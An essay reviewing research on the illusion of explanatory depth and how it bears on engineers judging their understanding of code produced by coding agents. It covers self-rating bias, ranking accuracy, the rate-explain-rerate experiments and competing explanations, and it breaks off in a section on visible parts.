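# The illusion of explanatory depth in engineers' judgements of their own understanding

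## Understanding a system and judging that one understands it

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to believe that one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. In their studies, people rated their understanding of zippers and other everyday devices, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. Later researchers found the same drop for both household devices and policy proposals, as Gaviria and Corredor note in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). The illusion matters in engineering because much of the work relies on someone's word that they understand a system, and increasingly that person did not write it.

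Suppose an engineer maintains the program that trains a language model. The program keeps running out of memory, so she asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code in response to instructions, to fix it. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) describes such agents as generating, debugging and testing software, and notes that the log of a failed attempt can run to hundreds of lines. This attempt succeeds. Instead of processing one large batch of text, the program now processes four small ones and combines the results before adjusting the model. The tests pass. The engineer reads the change, approves it and tells a colleague that she understands it.

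She might mean that she knows what the change does: training no longer crashes, and the model should come out the same as before. She might mean that she knows how to use it, by setting one number in a configuration file. Or she might mean that she knows how the parts produce the behaviour. Then she could explain why the program has to divide the summed results by four, and why the schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate would finish a quarter of the way through training if it counted small batches instead of adjustments. She might also only know where to look: she can open the file or ask the agent to explain it again. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) lists confusing access to knowledge with having it among the proposed causes of the illusion.

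Her click is a sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person that lets work go ahead. The record looks the same whichever of these she meant. An AI-built system is software, an experiment or a model whose design or code came largely from AI, so the training program is one if most of it was made this way.

### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Functional understanding is knowing what a system does and how to use it, while mechanistic understanding is knowing how its parts interact to produce its behaviour. The definitions vary slightly between papers. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* defines the functional kind in terms of purposes. For example, the functional explanation of an alarm clock's beeping is that it wakes the owner, and the mechanistic explanation is that a circuit has closed between a power source and a buzzer. Zemla and Corral's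 *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) instead defines functional understanding as knowing how to operate the device. The definition used here includes both purpose and operation.

Functional understanding is valuable partly because it does not depend on the mechanism, as Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld explain. Someone who recognises an alarm clock can predict the noise without knowing any electronics, and the prediction holds for clocks built quite differently. Similarly, the agent could have saved memory in another way, by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, and everything the engineer knows about the purpose of the change would still be true. But such predictions assume that the thing works as designed, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote, states outright. Someone setting an alarm can reasonably assume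 this, but an engineer reviewing a change has to check whether it is true.

Ordinary English does not distinguish between the two kinds of understanding. Zemla and Corral point out that a person who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Their experiments suggest that people also shift between the two meanings when they rate their own understanding. On a seven-point scale, students who saw photographs of devices with the parts exposed rated their understanding at 4.22 on average, compared with 5.37 for students who saw the same devices whole. The students were assigned to the pictures at random, so the two groups presumably knew about the same amount. The exposed parts most likely changed which kind of understanding the students had in mind.

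The engineer might also be thinking of how the change came about: what she asked for, what the agent tried, and why she accepted the result. A person can give a coherent account of this history and still be wrong about how the change works. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers working with coding agents, scores that account separately from the developer's explanation of the solution, and checks the explanation against the code the developer committed.

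### Two ways a self-rating can be wrong

A self-rating is a person's own score for how well they understand something. Suppose the engineer rates her understanding of the training program at 80 out of 100 and then takes a test on it. Across a group of such engineers, self-ratings can be too high or too low overall, or they can rank the engineers in a different order than the test scores do.

Bias is the error in level: the average gap between self-ratings and test scores. For *n* people with ratings *r* and scores *s*,

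bias = [(r₁ − s₁) + (r₂ − s₂) + … + (rₙ − sₙ)] / n

A positive bias means that people on average overrate themselves. Subtracting test scores from self-ratings only makes sense if both are on the same scale. A score of 60 per cent cannot be meaningfully subtracted from a rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) rescaled both to a range from 0 to 1 in an experiment with users of coding agents and chatbots, but this only gives the numbers common endpoints. A rating of 5 becomes 0.67, which does not mean that the person expected to get two thirds of the questions right. Asking people to predict their test score is cleaner because the prediction and the score are on the same scale.

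Ranking accuracy concerns order: how well self-ratings sort people, or systems, by how well they are really understood. A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau measures it by counting pairs. A pair of people is concordant if the one with the higher rating also has the higher score, and discordant if that person has the lower score. With no ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

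The result ranges from +1, when the ratings and the scores are in the same order, to −1, when their orders are exactly reversed. Because only order matters, the two need not share a scale.

Here are four invented engineers who took the same test, with two different sets of ratings they might have given themselves beforehand.

| Engineer | Test score | Inflated rating | Gap | Reversed rating | Gap |
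|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 90 | +30 | 30 | −30 |
| Ben | 50 | 80 | +30 | 45 | −5 |
| Chloe | 40 | 70 | +30 | 50 | +10 |
| Dev | 30 | 60 | +30 | 55 | +25 |

With the inflated ratings, the bias is (30 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 4 = +30. Four people make six pairs. In all six, the higher scorer also gave the higher rating, so tau is (6 − 0) / 6 = 1. With the reversed ratings, the bias is (−30 − 5 + 10 + 25) / 4 = 0. The lower scorer gave the higher rating in every pair, so tau is (0 − 6) / 6 = −1.

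Whether inflated or reversed ratings do more harm depends on the decision. If training breaks at night and the team wants to phone whoever knows the program best, it would call Ana, the right person, if it used the inflated ratings, and Dev, the worst choice of the four, if it used the reversed ones. If the team wants to know whether anyone reaches a pass mark of 70, the inflated ratings are more harmful because three of the four seem to pass and none does. The reversed ratings happen to give the correct answer, that nobody passes. But their bias is zero only because the individual errors, which average 17.5 points in size, cancel out, so it is not a sign of self-knowledge.

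The same split appears within one person. Bol and Hacker (2012), in *Calibration Research*, describe an invented student who expects to get 85 per cent of a test right and does, but is confident about the questions she misses and doubtful about the ones she gets right. They report that studies of reading comprehension have found little or no relation between accuracy of level and accuracy of order. Data on fifth-grade readers in *Metacognitive Monitoring in Reading Comprehension* look much like this example. The average bias was only 3.53 points, but individual gaps ran from −80 to +90. Accuracy of order, measured with gamma (a relative of tau that leaves out ties), was perfect for 27 per cent of the children, while 19 per cent had the order backwards, although the paper presents the individual figures as indicative only.

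Typical ranking accuracy is poor. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* puts the usual average gamma for readers judging their own comprehension at about 0.25 to 0.27. At that level, readers order roughly five pairs out of eight correctly, compared with four by chance.

The two kinds of accuracy also seem to have partly different sources. In *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,946 Chinese sixth-graders. The children's beliefs and motives about learning helped predict how high their estimates were overall, but were much less helpful in predicting whether a child's estimates rose and fell with that child's results. They also warn that gamma is not wholly free of bias. This might happen, for example, if an engineer gives every system the top rating, because there is then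 no ranking to check.

A correlation between people's ratings of their own understanding and their scores doesn't, on its own, show whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. The participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* who thought they understood their code better did tend to understand it better, which is evidence of self-knowledge. But the correlation would still exist if every participant had rated themselves 30 points too high.

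### Overconfidence, the Dunning-Kruger effect and wrong theories

*The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) separates three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are exact. These need not occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did and yet believe, wrongly, that they did worse than others. An engineer could therefore overrate her grasp of a difficult program while thinking that her colleagues understand it better.

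The illusion of explanatory depth differs from other forms of overestimation because it depends on the kind of knowledge being judged. Gaviria and Corredor report that in the 2002 experiments people overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Meyers and colleagues go further and describe some topics, including capital cities, as seemingly immune. A general habit of overrating oneself would not produce this difference. The distinction is less clear than these findings suggest, however, because Meyers and colleagues also found that trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. Trying to explain something may therefore partly lower confidence in general.

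The Dunning-Kruger effect is a claim about how misjudgement depends on expertise. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) argues that people with little expertise overrate themselves because they lack the expertise needed to notice the gap, while experts underrate their standing because they think too well of their peers. The illusion of explanatory depth involves no such dependence. Among the four engineers, the inflated ratings are 30 points too high for both the best and the worst. The reversed ratings do show the Dunning-Kruger pattern, with Dev 25 points too high and Ana 30 too low, although the group as a whole has no bias.

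Researchers disagree about whether the pattern reflects anything psychological, and anyone who gives engineers a comprehension test can produce it by accident. A test score depends on both knowledge and luck. Suppose that all four engineers deserve a score of 45, that each predicts exactly 45, and that luck with the questions spreads their scores out to 60, 50, 40 and 30. Ana, who scored 60, seems to underrate herself by 15 points, and Dev, who scored 30, seems to overrate himself by 15, although all four judged themselves perfectly. This effect, called regression to the mean, appears because the same score is used both to sort people by skill and to calculate their error, which critics call double-dipping.

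One remedy is to measure skill on a separate set of questions. *Skill and self-knowledge* did so and still found the pattern, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and the error in people's estimates of their own scores. Differences in performance accounted for nearly all of the pattern, and differences in self-insight for almost none. If everyone guesses near the middle, weak performers will overestimate their scores and strong performers will underestimate theirs, however well they know themselves.

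Dunning replies that the effect survives, somewhat reduced, when researchers sort economics students by their earlier grades rather than by the exam result they were predicting. He also cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it before seeing themselves on video. Luck doesn't obviously explain this, but the result would be much the same if the whole class had assumed that they had passed.

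Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, go further and report the reverse of the effect. They reanalysed a replication with several thousand participants, allowing for chance in both the predictions and the scores, and found that people with high expectations performed better and were also more overconfident. Present evidence does not justify assuming that the engineers who understand a system least overrate their understanding most. The standard experiment on explanatory depth avoids this dispute because it compares each person's earlier and later ratings and does not sort people by score.

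A wrong theory causes a different problem. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested at 5 per cent, compounded annually for 20 years, which grows to £265. People who assume linear growth confidently answer £200 because they have a rule and have applied it correctly, while people without a rule are more aware that they do not know.

The engineer could be in the same position. Suppose she believes that averaging the averages of several small batches always gives the average over one large batch. It does if the batches are the same size. But if one batch has 100 words with an average error of 2, and another has 300 words with an average error of 4, the average of the averages is 3, while the average over all 400 words is 3.5. A program built on her belief would train a slightly different model from the old one, but she could still explain fluently, step by step, why the two models should be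 the same.

Trying to explain a system helps an engineer notice that she doesn't know its mechanism, because she gets stuck partway through. It is little help if she has the mechanism wrong, because she can still finish the explanation. Learning Subwiki's *Illusion of explanatory depth*, a wiki page and so a weak authority, similarly claims that reflection usually reveals shallow understanding but usually doesn't reveal a misconception.

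A correct answer can hide a mistaken understanding. In the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) report in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that Newton calculated the right answer but gave a reason for it that would have produced wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. Checking his calculation would not have exposed the mistake, but asking him about different dice could have.

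## The experiment in which people rate, explain and rate again

Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 paper, *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, reports twelve studies, most of which use the same procedure. Other psychologists have since reused it with small changes. Much of the evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth is therefore a drop between two ratings that a person gives of their own understanding in one sitting. The strength of that evidence depends on what happens between the ratings.

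### The procedure, step by step

A participant first learns to use a scale from 1, a shallow understanding, to 7, a deep and expert one. Because the numbers alone are vague, the experimenters give examples. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes one about the crossbow, in which words and pictures show the participant what an explanation at level 1, level 4 and level 7 would look like. Without this training, a lower second rating might only mean that the participant had started with a lenient idea of what a 6 was.

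Next she rates how well she feels she understands each of 48 items, such as can openers and zippers. The experimenters then ask her to explain four of them in writing. *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (Wilson and Marsh, 2024) uses a version adapted from the original, in which participants must set out an unbroken sequence of steps and say exactly how each one leads to the next. For a zipper, she has to go beyond writing that the slider joins the two rows of teeth and explain how it brings them together at an angle, so that each tooth can slip in behind the one opposite, and why the teeth then hold when someone pulls the fabric sideways.

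The participant rates her understanding of the zipper again, and most later studies stop there. The original procedure continues with a diagnostic question that she can answer only if she knows the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, used the same sequence with a zipper and an air pump, and asked how pulling the pump's handle makes air enter the chamber. After the diagnostic question, the participant rates her understanding again, reads a short explanation by an expert and gives two more ratings.

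| When she rates | What she rates |
|---|---|
| After the training | Her understanding of every item on the list |
| After writing an explanation | Her understanding of that item |
| After the diagnostic question | Her understanding of that item |
| After reading the expert's account | How well she had understood the item before reading it |
| At the end | How well she understands the item now |

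In the 2002 studies, the final rating went back up, as one would expect if people had just learned something from the expert. This rise makes it less likely that earlier ratings fell simply because people were tired of answering the same question.

Researchers do not all calculate the drop from the same pair of ratings, so it measures slightly different things in different papers. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz compared the first rating with the one after the diagnostic question, which they had decided beforehand was the better estimate of what people knew. Wilson and Marsh compared the first rating with the one straight after the explanation.

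The drop in ratings is smaller than the word "illusion" might suggest. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate of 0.49 standard deviations, based on two of the 2002 device studies. By the same calculation, a researcher needs about 64 people per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In Wilson and Marsh's experiment, ratings of the devices that people explained fell by roughly half a point on the seven-point scale.

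The drop also varies between devices. In an earlier sample of 51 people that Wilson describes, ratings fell by 0.37 standard deviations for can openers and 0.83 for car ignition systems, while a fifth device showed no significant fall. Most studies average over devices, which hides this variation and makes their results a poor guide to how far ratings would fall for any particular device. An engineer's rating of how well they understand their training program could fall as little as the ratings for can openers or as much as those for ignition systems.

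### Facts, procedures, stories and children

Rozenblit and Keil used their first six studies to show that people rate their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain how they work. In the next four, they compared devices with other kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell for natural phenomena as they did for devices, but they fell much less for facts and stories, and not at all for procedures, such as making an international phone call. They used the last two studies to look for causes of the drop.

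Rozenblit and Keil attribute the difference to how easily people can check their own knowledge. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru can try to recall it and see whether a name comes to mind. Someone making an international call knows it has worked when the other phone rings. People retell films often enough to find out how well they do it. An explanation of a zipper is harder to check in one's head because it can always go into more detail, from the slider to the teeth to the shape of a single tooth, and there is no obvious point at which it is complete. Few adults have ever had to explain a zipper, so few have had a chance to find out whether they can.

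Children show the drop too, at least from about the age of seven. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran two studies of 48 children each, from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second- and fourth-graders lowered their ratings of how well they understood mechanical devices after trying to explain them, but did not do so for procedures. The kindergartners showed no clear drop for devices.

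When people's ratings don't drop after they explain, that is only weak evidence that their first ratings were sound. A rating drops only if it was too high at first and the person notices this after explaining. A child who explains a toaster badly and gives herself full marks again shows no drop, and neither does an engineer who fluently explains a wrong theory of her program without noticing the error. For the same reason, a smaller drop in five-year-olds than in nine-year-olds would not by itself show that the younger children judge their understanding better.

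The finding on procedures has held up better than the one on stories. Meyers, who led the 2023 work on unrelated phenomena, later ran further experiments for a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024). People's ratings of their understanding fell after they explained the plots of familiar films, contrary to the earlier result, but again did not fall for common procedures. If stories are subject to the illusion after all, it isn't confined to knowledge of mechanisms, and the explanation in terms of checking needs some revision, since people do retell films.

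### What a fall between two ratings measures

Bias is a self-rating minus a test score. The drop is a self-rating minus another self-rating:

drop = rating before explaining − rating after explaining

The experiment doesn't test how well people understand what they are rating. Suppose an engineer rates her understanding of a program at 6, tries to explain it, and then rates it at 4. If the correct rating is 4, her first rating was two points too high. If it is 5, her first rating was one point too high and her second is one point too low. If it is 6, her first rating was right and trying to explain the program made her underrate herself. The drop is two points in each case, so a researcher who calls it an illusion has to assume that the second rating is closer to the truth.

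Some evidence supports that assumption. In Wilson and Marsh's experiment, two research assistants independently counted the causal links in each explanation, the places where one part acts on another. People whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings more. According to the fuller analysis in Wilson, each extra link was associated with a fall about 0.08 points smaller. Five extra links would therefore correspond to a difference of about 0.4 points, which is large compared with the average fall of half a point.

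The participants' own estimates of their explanations' completeness also predicted the fall, but this is less impressive because they gave those estimates after the second rating. Someone who has just lowered her rating to 3 will probably not call her explanation 90 per cent complete. The link count did not predict the fall reliably. In Wilson's second experiment, with 133 people, the best-fitting model excluded it but retained the participants' judgements of completeness. The later ratings seem to reflect how people felt the explanation went, but it is less certain that they reflect how it actually went.

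### Would people rate themselves lower the second time anyway?

Wilson considers regression to the mean as a rival explanation. Extreme first ratings may be partly errors, so second ratings would move back towards the average. But random error can lower a group's average only if researchers keep the people or items with high first ratings and discard the others. Suppose three people all deserve a 4 but carelessly rate themselves 6, 4 and 2. When they rate again, the 6 will tend to fall and the 2 will tend to rise, so the average will stay at about 4. Wilson and Marsh did not select people or devices by their first ratings. They fixed the devices in advance, and one half of their participants explained the six devices that the other half did not.

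A more serious possibility is a change that pushes everyone's ratings in the same direction. People might become more cautious or modest just because they are asked twice. They might also take the request for an explanation as a hint. In Wilson and Marsh's version, participants read that the experimenters would "like to probe your knowledge in a little more detail". A student who reads this, struggles for a few minutes to explain a zipper and then sees the same scale again could reasonably guess that she is supposed to lower her rating.

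The results for procedures are the best reply available within the original design. People rated procedures, wrote them out and rated them again on the same scale, and their ratings did not fall. If repetition or the hint were enough to produce a drop, procedures should have shown one. But the hint might work only on people who already feel unsure. Someone who has just correctly written out how to cook pasta has good reason to keep her rating, whatever she thinks the experimenter would like, unlike someone who has just explained a zipper badly. The hint could therefore contribute to the drop for devices without causing one for procedures.

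The size of the drop also depends on details of the experiment that have little to do with what people know. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave 83 students one of two versions of the first question. Some rated their general understanding of zippers and air pumps, as in 2002, while others rated how deeply they understood the physical workings. The more specific question reduced the drop by 0.6 standard deviations and eliminated it for the air pump. This suggests that some of the drop occurs because people first rate how well they understand what a device does, and afterwards rate how well they understand its mechanism.

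In their other manipulation, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave students one of two tasks between the first rating and the explanation. Some students listed things that are similar to a zipper but lack a crucial feature, and wrote sentences comparing them. Others just described what a zipper looks like. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz expected the comparisons to bring out how the parts relate, and so to improve the explanations and reduce the drop in ratings. Instead the drop grew by 0.45 standard deviations, mainly because of the zipper. The two groups presumably knew about the same amount about zippers when they arrived, so a few minutes of a different preliminary task changed how large their illusion appeared to be.

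The basic procedure has no group that rates twice without explaining anything in between. A 2016 study by Johnson and colleagues, cited by Wilson and Marsh, made a related comparison. It found that people who only reflected carefully on an explanation, without writing it, also lowered their ratings, though by less than people who wrote one. Writing therefore adds to the drop, but some of the drop occurs before anyone starts writing and gets stuck.

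### Explaining a zipper and doubting one's knowledge of snow

The usual account of the drop in ratings is that a person who tries to explain a zipper finds specific gaps in her knowledge of zippers. If that were all, her ratings of other things should not change. Meyers and colleagues tested this in 2023 in three experiments, registering their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 240 people each rated their understanding of six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the item they had explained and also for devices they had not. Across the three experiments, the effect extended to quite remote topics. After trying to explain a zipper, people reported knowing less about how snow forms, even though thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in anyone's knowledge of snow.

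Ratings could still have fallen simply because people rate everything lower the second time. The later two experiments therefore added a control group, whose members copied out an explanation supplied by the experimenters instead of composing their own. Their ratings also fell, but significantly less than those of people who had to come up with an explanation, so trying to explain accounts for only part of the drop.

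The size of each part is hard to estimate because copying an explanation can itself change a person's rating. Someone who copies out a detailed account of a zipper may learn how zippers work, which should raise her rating of her understanding, but she may also see that there was more to know than she thought, which should lower it. A group that spent the same few minutes on an unrelated task would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of repeating the rating.

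Wilson also objects that Meyers and colleagues put all six second ratings on a single page, which invites people to compare the items. In the original procedure, people re-rate one item directly after explaining it. Meyers and colleagues also analysed explained and unexplained items separately and warned readers against comparing the two drops in ratings.

Wilson and Marsh designed their experiment to make that comparison. They analysed ratings from 69 undergraduates, who each rated their understanding of twelve household devices and then explained six, re-rating each one straight after explaining it. The students re-rated the other six devices, one at a time, only after finishing all six explanations. Wilson and Marsh predicted that explaining some devices would also lower the ratings of the unexplained ones. Wilson adds that they expected a smaller fall for these than for the explained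 devices.

Students' ratings fell more for the devices they had not explained than for those they had. Over all twelve devices, the average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. The averages that Wilson and Marsh report imply that ratings fell to about 3.6 for the explained devices and about 3.2 for the unexplained ones, from nearly the same starting point. The quality of a student's explanations predicted the fall for the explained devices but did not significantly predict the fall for the others.

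Wilson and Marsh suggest that the students may have overgeneralised. That is possible, but the experiment cannot show it, because nobody tested what the students knew about the six devices they had not explained. If they had overrated all twelve by a full point, the larger fall was the more accurate correction. Every student also re-rated the unexplained devices last, after six attempts at explanation, but re-rated the first explained device after only one. If each attempt lowers confidence a little further, the unexplained devices would come out lowest even if explaining a device had no special effect on its own rating.

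In an earlier dissertation, Roeder (2016) found the opposite order. One group re-rated items they had explained and another re-rated items they hadn't, and ratings fell less in the second group. Roeder's follow-up experiments do not settle the question, partly because they used items such as procedures, for which explaining normally produces no drop that could spread to other items. Several studies have now found that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of others, but their results differ on whether this effect is weaker or stronger than for the thing explained.

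### The two-effects account

Meyers's thesis offers a way to fit these results together. Across six preregistered experiments and a reanalysis of existing data, people consistently lowered their ratings both for what they had explained and for what they had not. According to the thesis, the account that fits best is that people who fail to explain something notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also temporarily feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

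Meyers used ChatGPT to score how good people's explanations were, then calculated how far each person's first rating of their own understanding exceeded that score. People with a larger excess lowered their ratings more, but only for the item they had explained. This is evidence that they noticed particular gaps in their understanding of that item.

However, the first rating is used to calculate both the drop and the excess, so the two would correlate somewhat even if nobody discovered a gap. Someone who carelessly gives a 7 where she would normally give a 5 adds two points to her excess, and probably two points to her drop once she gives a more considered second rating. The same double use of a measurement complicates the Dunning-Kruger effect. Wilson's count of causal links avoids the problem because it does not use the first rating, but it gave a clear result in only one of the two experiments.

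Another result in the thesis is harder to explain simply. When Meyers added common procedures to a design that had previously produced the illusion, participants showed no illusion. Perhaps explaining or rating things they did know how to do kept up their confidence, or changed their idea of what the scale was for. Either way, whether someone seems to have the illusion about one item can depend on the other items on the list. An engineer who rates a difficult training program among routine tasks might show a smaller drop than one who knows it equally well but rates it among other difficult programs.

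The word "temporarily" is also open to question. Wilson's second experiment brought 133 students back after seven to ten days and asked them to rate how well they understood the devices at that moment, without trying to recall their earlier answers. Their ratings of the devices they had explained had recovered slightly but were still well below their initial ratings. They rated six new devices, including a humidifier and a washing machine, at about 2.9 on average, which was not statistically different from their ratings of the devices they had seen in the first session. When they then explained some of the new devices, their ratings hardly changed, going from 2.91 to 2.82.

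Wilson takes this as evidence that the lower confidence lasts and spreads to devices that people have not previously considered. But the students may have remembered from the first session that they would have to explain the devices, and what kind of understanding the scale measured, which gave them good reason to start with low ratings. The new devices might also have been less familiar to begin with, and there was no comparison group of newcomers. Still, a passing mood would be unlikely to last a week. Whatever the students retained affected how they answered the question in general more than what they believed about any one device.

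The two effects would improve self-ratings in different ways. A general loss of confidence lowers every rating by about the same amount. This can reduce bias if the ratings were too high, but it doesn't improve ranking accuracy because the order stays the same. Suppose the engineer rates her understanding of the training program at 6, the data pipeline at 5 and the evaluation code at 4. If explaining the training program makes her take a point off each, her ratings become 5, 4 and 3, and the data pipeline could still be the one she understands least. She can improve the order only by noticing gaps in particular systems, and she has looked for gaps in just one of the three. The order could even get worse. Wilson and Marsh's students ended up giving lower ratings to the devices they had not tried to explain than to the ones they had.

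## Why people feel they understand more than they do

People often lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain a zipper, but that doesn't explain why the ratings were so high in the first place. Psychologists have proposed several reasons, and Meyers and colleagues, who list most of them, suggest that more than one may contribute. The reason matters in practice. If the engineer overrates her understanding of the training program because she misreads the question, her team can reword it, but rewording may not help if she is counting the coding agent's knowledge as her own. None of the experiments in this section involved people reviewing code, so the implications for her are predictions.

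### Answering a different question

When asked how well they understand how something works, people may instead rate how well they know what it does and how to use it. Nearly everyone can staple two sheets of paper together, so nearly everyone rates their understanding of staplers highly. That rating fairly reflects their ability to use a stapler, but the question was meant to measure their understanding of its mechanism.

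Zemla and Corral ran the best-known direct test, in which they showed photographs of devices to 329 students. For 40 of the 41 devices, students who saw the parts exposed gave lower ratings on average than students who saw the device whole. The exception was the spray bottle, for which the two groups' ratings hardly differed. But the students may also have lowered their ratings for another reason. A student who sees a stapler in six pieces and doesn't recognise half of them has just learned that she knows less about staplers than she thought, so it would be sensible for her to lower her rating whichever question she had in mind.

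Zemla and Corral therefore ran a second experiment without pictures, in which 381 students rated the same devices. Alongside each device, one group also judged a true-or-false statement about a purpose, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another group judged statements about mechanisms, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. A third group only rated the devices. None of the statements concerned the devices on the list, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

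| Statements the students judged | Average rating of understanding |
|---|---|
| About mechanisms | 4.84 |
| About purposes | 5.10 |
| None | 5.11 |

Students the experimenters nudged to think about purposes gave almost the same ratings as students they left alone. This would be expected if people think about purposes by default, although Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the lack of a difference.

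The mechanism statements lowered ratings by only about a quarter of a point, compared with 1.15 points for the photographs. Perhaps a statement about scars is a weak reminder that staplers have mechanisms. Or perhaps the photographs lowered ratings mostly because the parts were unfamiliar.

The mechanism statements were also harder than the purpose statements, so they may have lowered the students' confidence in general. Zemla and Corral reply that the devices whose ratings differed most in one experiment tended to differ most in the other, which a general loss of confidence would not obviously produce. The correlation was only 0.32, though, so the two sets of differences share about a tenth of their variation. Zemla and Corral suggest a cleaner test in which people are given difficult maths problems to see whether their ratings of how well they understand staplers fall as much.

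This explanation makes sense of an otherwise odd result, which counts in its favour. Meyers and colleagues found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about other things. If explaining a zipper gets people thinking about mechanisms, they may read every later question as one about mechanisms too.

Confusing function with mechanism is a less convincing explanation of the illusion for things that have no function, such as earthquakes. Rozenblit and Keil included natural phenomena in 2002 for this reason, and according to Zemla and Corral they still found the illusion. It was perhaps slightly weaker than for devices, but the difference was only marginally significant, and they concluded that this confusion was a small factor. Gaviria and Corredor found that 255 Colombian students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, such as the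 creation of the FARC guerrilla movement, about one point lower on a seven-point scale after trying to explain them. Although a guerrilla movement may have aims, the students are unlikely to have mistaken knowing how to use one for knowing how it began.

Confusing function with mechanism probably inflates ratings when the question is vague, but it can't fully explain the illusion, even for devices. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked students specifically about physical workings, the illusion disappeared for the air pump but only shrank for the zipper. People in the standard experiment also see a worked example of a mechanistic explanation before they rate anything, so they should already know what the question means.

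The prediction is that the engineer will rate herself lower if a colleague asks how well she understands the way the four small batches combine into one adjustment than if the colleague asks how well she understands the change. But Zemla and Corral point out that someone who understands how a device works better than what it is for should give a *higher* rating when thinking about its mechanism. Their example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose exact purpose is still uncertain. A software example is a routine whose every line is clear but which nobody remembers the reason for. If asking about mechanism raised reviewers' ratings for routines like that, a general loss of confidence could not be the cause.

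### Thinking in outline

Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla proposed in 2010 that people overrate their understanding because they think about things abstractly. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) describe abstract thinking as extracting the gist of an object, and concrete thinking as attending to its specific features. "A pen puts ink on paper" is an abstract description, and it seems complete. People notice the gaps in their understanding only when they think about the ball, the socket and the ink, and wonder why the ink doesn't leak out.

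The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Alter and colleagues asked some people how well they understood "how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work", instead of how a ballpoint pen works. The illusion was smaller with the longer wording. That wording makes people think about details, but it also makes clear that the question is about mechanism, so either could explain the result. Zemla and Corral cite the result as support for the idea that people confuse function with mechanism, and Zemla is also an author of the Alter paper.

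Another of the 2010 experiments comes closer to separating them. Before the usual procedure, people explained either why or how they did ordinary things, such as driving a car, getting dressed or backing up a computer. The why question is meant to make people think abstractly, and the how question concretely. The exercise changed the size of the drop but had no detectable effect on the initial ratings.

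This is a problem for the abstraction account, which was supposed to explain why the initial ratings are too high. If those ratings were about the same in both groups, most of the difference must have arisen afterwards, when people explained the devices and rated themselves again. Zemla and Corral offer two possible reasons for the similar initial ratings. Describing how to drive a car produces a list of actions, which is not much like thinking about an engine. The worked example at the start may also have already fixed how people understood the scale. Either could be right, but if so, the experiment is a weak test of abstraction.

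Körner and colleagues expected powerful people to have a larger illusion of explanatory depth, because earlier research had linked feeling powerful to thinking abstractly. They tested this in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. In one, participants imagined either choosing a flatmate for their large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

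This alone is weak evidence against the abstraction account, because the assumed link between power and abstract thinking may be wrong. Their reanalysis of the earlier findings that connect abstract thinking to the illusion is a more serious problem for the account. They concluded that those findings have "only weak evidential value", meaning that the published results alone give little reason to believe in the effect.

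A magazine report on a different set of experiments suggests that the useful part of the longer wording may be the prompt to think about causes in sequence. In 2016, Johnson and colleagues studied people who reflected on an explanation without writing it. They told participants to think about explaining an object "in a step-by-step, causally connected manner". According to The Psychologist, the instructions worked less well without that phrase. Asking people to guess the number of steps in an explanation of what the parts do brought no further benefit. So mentioning parts may help only when people aren't already thinking about causes in sequence.

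If abstraction inflates ratings, the engineer should rate her understanding higher just after reading the title of the change, "reduce memory use during training", than just after listing its steps. But confusing function with mechanism could produce the same result, since the title also states a purpose. A better test would use something with no purpose, such as an unexplained jump in the program's error halfway through training. Abstraction should inflate her rating of how well she understands the jump, but confusion about function should not.

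### Parts in plain view

Rozenblit and Keil suspected that people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. Someone standing next to a bicycle, for example, can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and may then think they remember what they are only seeing. In Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 data, people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a higher ratio of visible to hidden parts, and the correlation was strong.

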